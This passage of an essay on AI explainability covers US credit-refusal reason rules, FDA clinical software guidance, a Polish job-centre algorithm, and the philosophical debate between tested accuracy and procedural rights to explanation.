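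The applicant also has a practical reason to want her own explanation: the officer may not share her interests. The European Union guidance describes research with 1,400 professionals on recruitment and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. If only the officer receives a warning, it protects the applicant only when the officer is willing and able to act on it.

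In Poland, job centre advisers could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups for different levels of support. But the advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A job seeker who knew the reasons for the classification could have challenged it without waiting for an adviser.

### Credit and clinical software in the United States

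American law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used modern AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, lenders can give much less than a full explanation. The commentary states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against them. A notice could list only "income" and "number of existing loans". The applicant could check whether the lender had those facts right, but the notice wouldn't show how much either would have to change for approval.

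The commentary also accepts several ways to choose the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for everybody who applied, or with the average for people who only just qualified. The two methods can produce different answers:

| | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, people who only just qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 24 |
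| Existing loans | 10 | 18 | 19 |

In this invented example, the first method gives income as the main reason, because the applicant is 15 points below average on income and 8 below on loans. The second method gives existing loans as the main reason, because the gap is 9 points on loans and 4 on income. Both reasons are true, so the law gives the applicant a reason she can contest but leaves the lender some choice over which one she hears.

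The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender can't omit a reason because its model is too opaque. In 2023 it added that a reason from a standard checklist isn't enough if it doesn't reflect what led to the refusal. Circulars interpret the law without adding to it, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on such guidance.

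US rules on clinical software protect the professional's judgement instead of giving patients reasons. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify for the exemption, even if they explain their results well.

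The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relaxed parts of its guidance in January 2026. For example, it no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software would otherwise be exempt. The condition about independent review remains because it is in the statute.

An alert that gave no basis for its advice would fail this condition, but a hospital might still be able to use it if the manufacturer met the rules for medical devices. Those rules can include giving the FDA evidence that the product is safe and effective. American law thus allows evidence of performance to replace an explanation that the doctor can review. Philosophers disagree about whether this is acceptable.

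### The case for tested accuracy

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should not put explanation before accuracy where doctors don't understand the underlying causes of a disease. As *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) recounts his argument, doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they work, so it would be inconsistent to demand more of AI. A less accurate system would also leave some diseases undiagnosed and send some patients for unnecessary tests. If an opaque system detects 90 of 100 cancers and an explainable one detects 80, using the explainable one leaves ten more patients undiagnosed.

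Durán and Jongsma, writing about medical AI in 2021, also consider reliability sufficient, but their definition of it requires more than a good test score. They would reject an AI system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces, even if it did well on a test, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

Krishnan, a philosopher who argued in 2020 against a general requirement of interpretability, applies the same argument to discrimination. A bank can compare refusal rates and errors across groups and correct unfair differences without explaining any decision. This works well for the risk committee, which has the figures, but a single applicant doesn't have them. Even a model that treats groups equally on average can misjudge her.

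The strongest reply to London is that a system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the final decisions, because people decide how to use its output. Buijsman cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters who used an AI system that was 85% accurate did worse overall than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

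But a defender of London's position can respond by testing people and AI together, as the Swedish breast screening trial did when it compared the cancers found under two complete procedures. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results overall, there is no outcome-based argument against using it instead of a less accurate explainable process.

### The procedural case

Other philosophers argue that people deserve explanations even if these don't improve results, and Buijsman brings together several of their arguments. Vredenburgh argues that explanations support informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests, work within a system of rules and hold others to account for mistakes. Vaassen connects explanations with personal autonomy, because people need to know how decisions about them are made in order to shape their own lives. Chan argues that respecting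 a patient's dignity requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or treatment. Lazar bases the duty to explain on democratic legitimacy, because organisations that use AI to make decisions exercise power over people.

These writers don't think good results are enough. If the loan applicant's bank replaced its appeals process with a very accurate system that silently corrected mistakes, the system might reverse as many wrong refusals as before, but applicants could no longer present their side or plan how to get a different result.

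One reply is that people can have much of this control without an explanation of each decision. The bank could publish what its model aims to predict, how accurate and biased the model is, and how well the appeals process works. Applicants could then object to the model as a whole. Buijsman has also defended this kind of transparency, but considers it insufficient for individual decisions. An applicant may agree that the bank uses the right data and makes few mistakes, yet believe it drew the wrong conclusion about her.

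A stronger reply is that insisting on explanations can restrict people's choices. A patient who cares about controlling her own life may want the most accurate diagnosis available, even if nobody can explain it. If she had knowingly chosen it, withholding it for the sake of her autonomy would be odd. This argument is weaker for the loan applicant, who usually cannot choose how the bank assesses her and whose main protection is the ability to challenge the result.

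The procedural argument for explanations also doesn't require them to be complete. Applicants need the reasons that bear on their objection, and a long account of the model might make these harder to find. But the reasons have to be true. An applicant who spends a year increasing her income because of an unsound explanation has less control over her life than one who is aware that she doesn't know the reason for the decision.

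### Whether better outcomes require explanations

Buijsman argues that people who care only about outcomes should often favour explainability too. His first reason is that people find it hard to rely on AI appropriately. They ignore good advice when they can't tell that it is good, and they stop checking the AI's advice when it has usually been right. An explanation showing that the AI combined the right features in a sensible way could help with both problems.

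As he acknowledges, the experiments so far give this step little support. He suggests that common kinds of explanation fail because they don't give people real understanding. In several studies, participants who saw such explanations were no better at predicting what the AI would do next. If he is right, the experiments neither refute nor support the value of explanations that do convey understanding. Some studies he cites did find that explanations reduced overreliance, but those explanations made the AI's answer easier to check, which supports Fok and Weld's thesis more than his.

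His second reason concerns mistakes that the overseer misses. A person who can see only the data and the system's accuracy may not be able to spot faulty reasoning, so an appeal is less likely to correct it. Developers may also need to know the cause of an error to prevent a repeat. Some causes are easy to guess from the output, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. Buijsman expects explanations to help with subtler errors, but concedes that this may be partly wishful thinking, since developers have few ways to change a model's behaviour other than retraining it.

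The argument about appeals is the more convincing of the two for the person affected, because it doesn't depend on a busy overseer reading explanations closely. An applicant has a strong incentive to read hers, and she knows facts about her own life that the bank may lack. Few of the experiments described earlier tested this argument, because they measured overseers' decisions rather than the success of appeals.

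Buijsman does not conclude that organisations should ban opaque AI from important decisions. He wants them to keep its output separate from the final decision, so that a person can explain that decision without referring to the AI. He gives three examples:

- A sepsis system suggests possible diagnoses and further tests, and the doctor bases the diagnosis on the results.
- In breast screening, one radiologist and an AI system examine each scan independently, and either can send the woman for more tests.
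- A health insurer's system automatically pays claims with high scores, and an employee assesses the others without AI assistance.

This works well when the person's reasons are the actual reasons for the decision. But in the sepsis example, the doctor can explain a diagnosis from the test results and still may not know why the system never suggested a different test. A patient whose illness the system overlooked would get a sound explanation that left out the source of the mistake.

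The bank could copy the insurer by automatically approving applicants with high scores and giving the rest to officers who can't see the scores. An officer would then be responsible for each refusal, and the applicant could contest the officer's reasons. Officers would need more time for each file, and they might still be inclined to refuse, knowing that the model hadn't approved it. Automatic approvals also need more care in lending than in insurance. Buijsman sees no need for anyone to contest an approved claim, but a borrower who gets a loan she can't afford may later have good reason to ask why the bank approved it.
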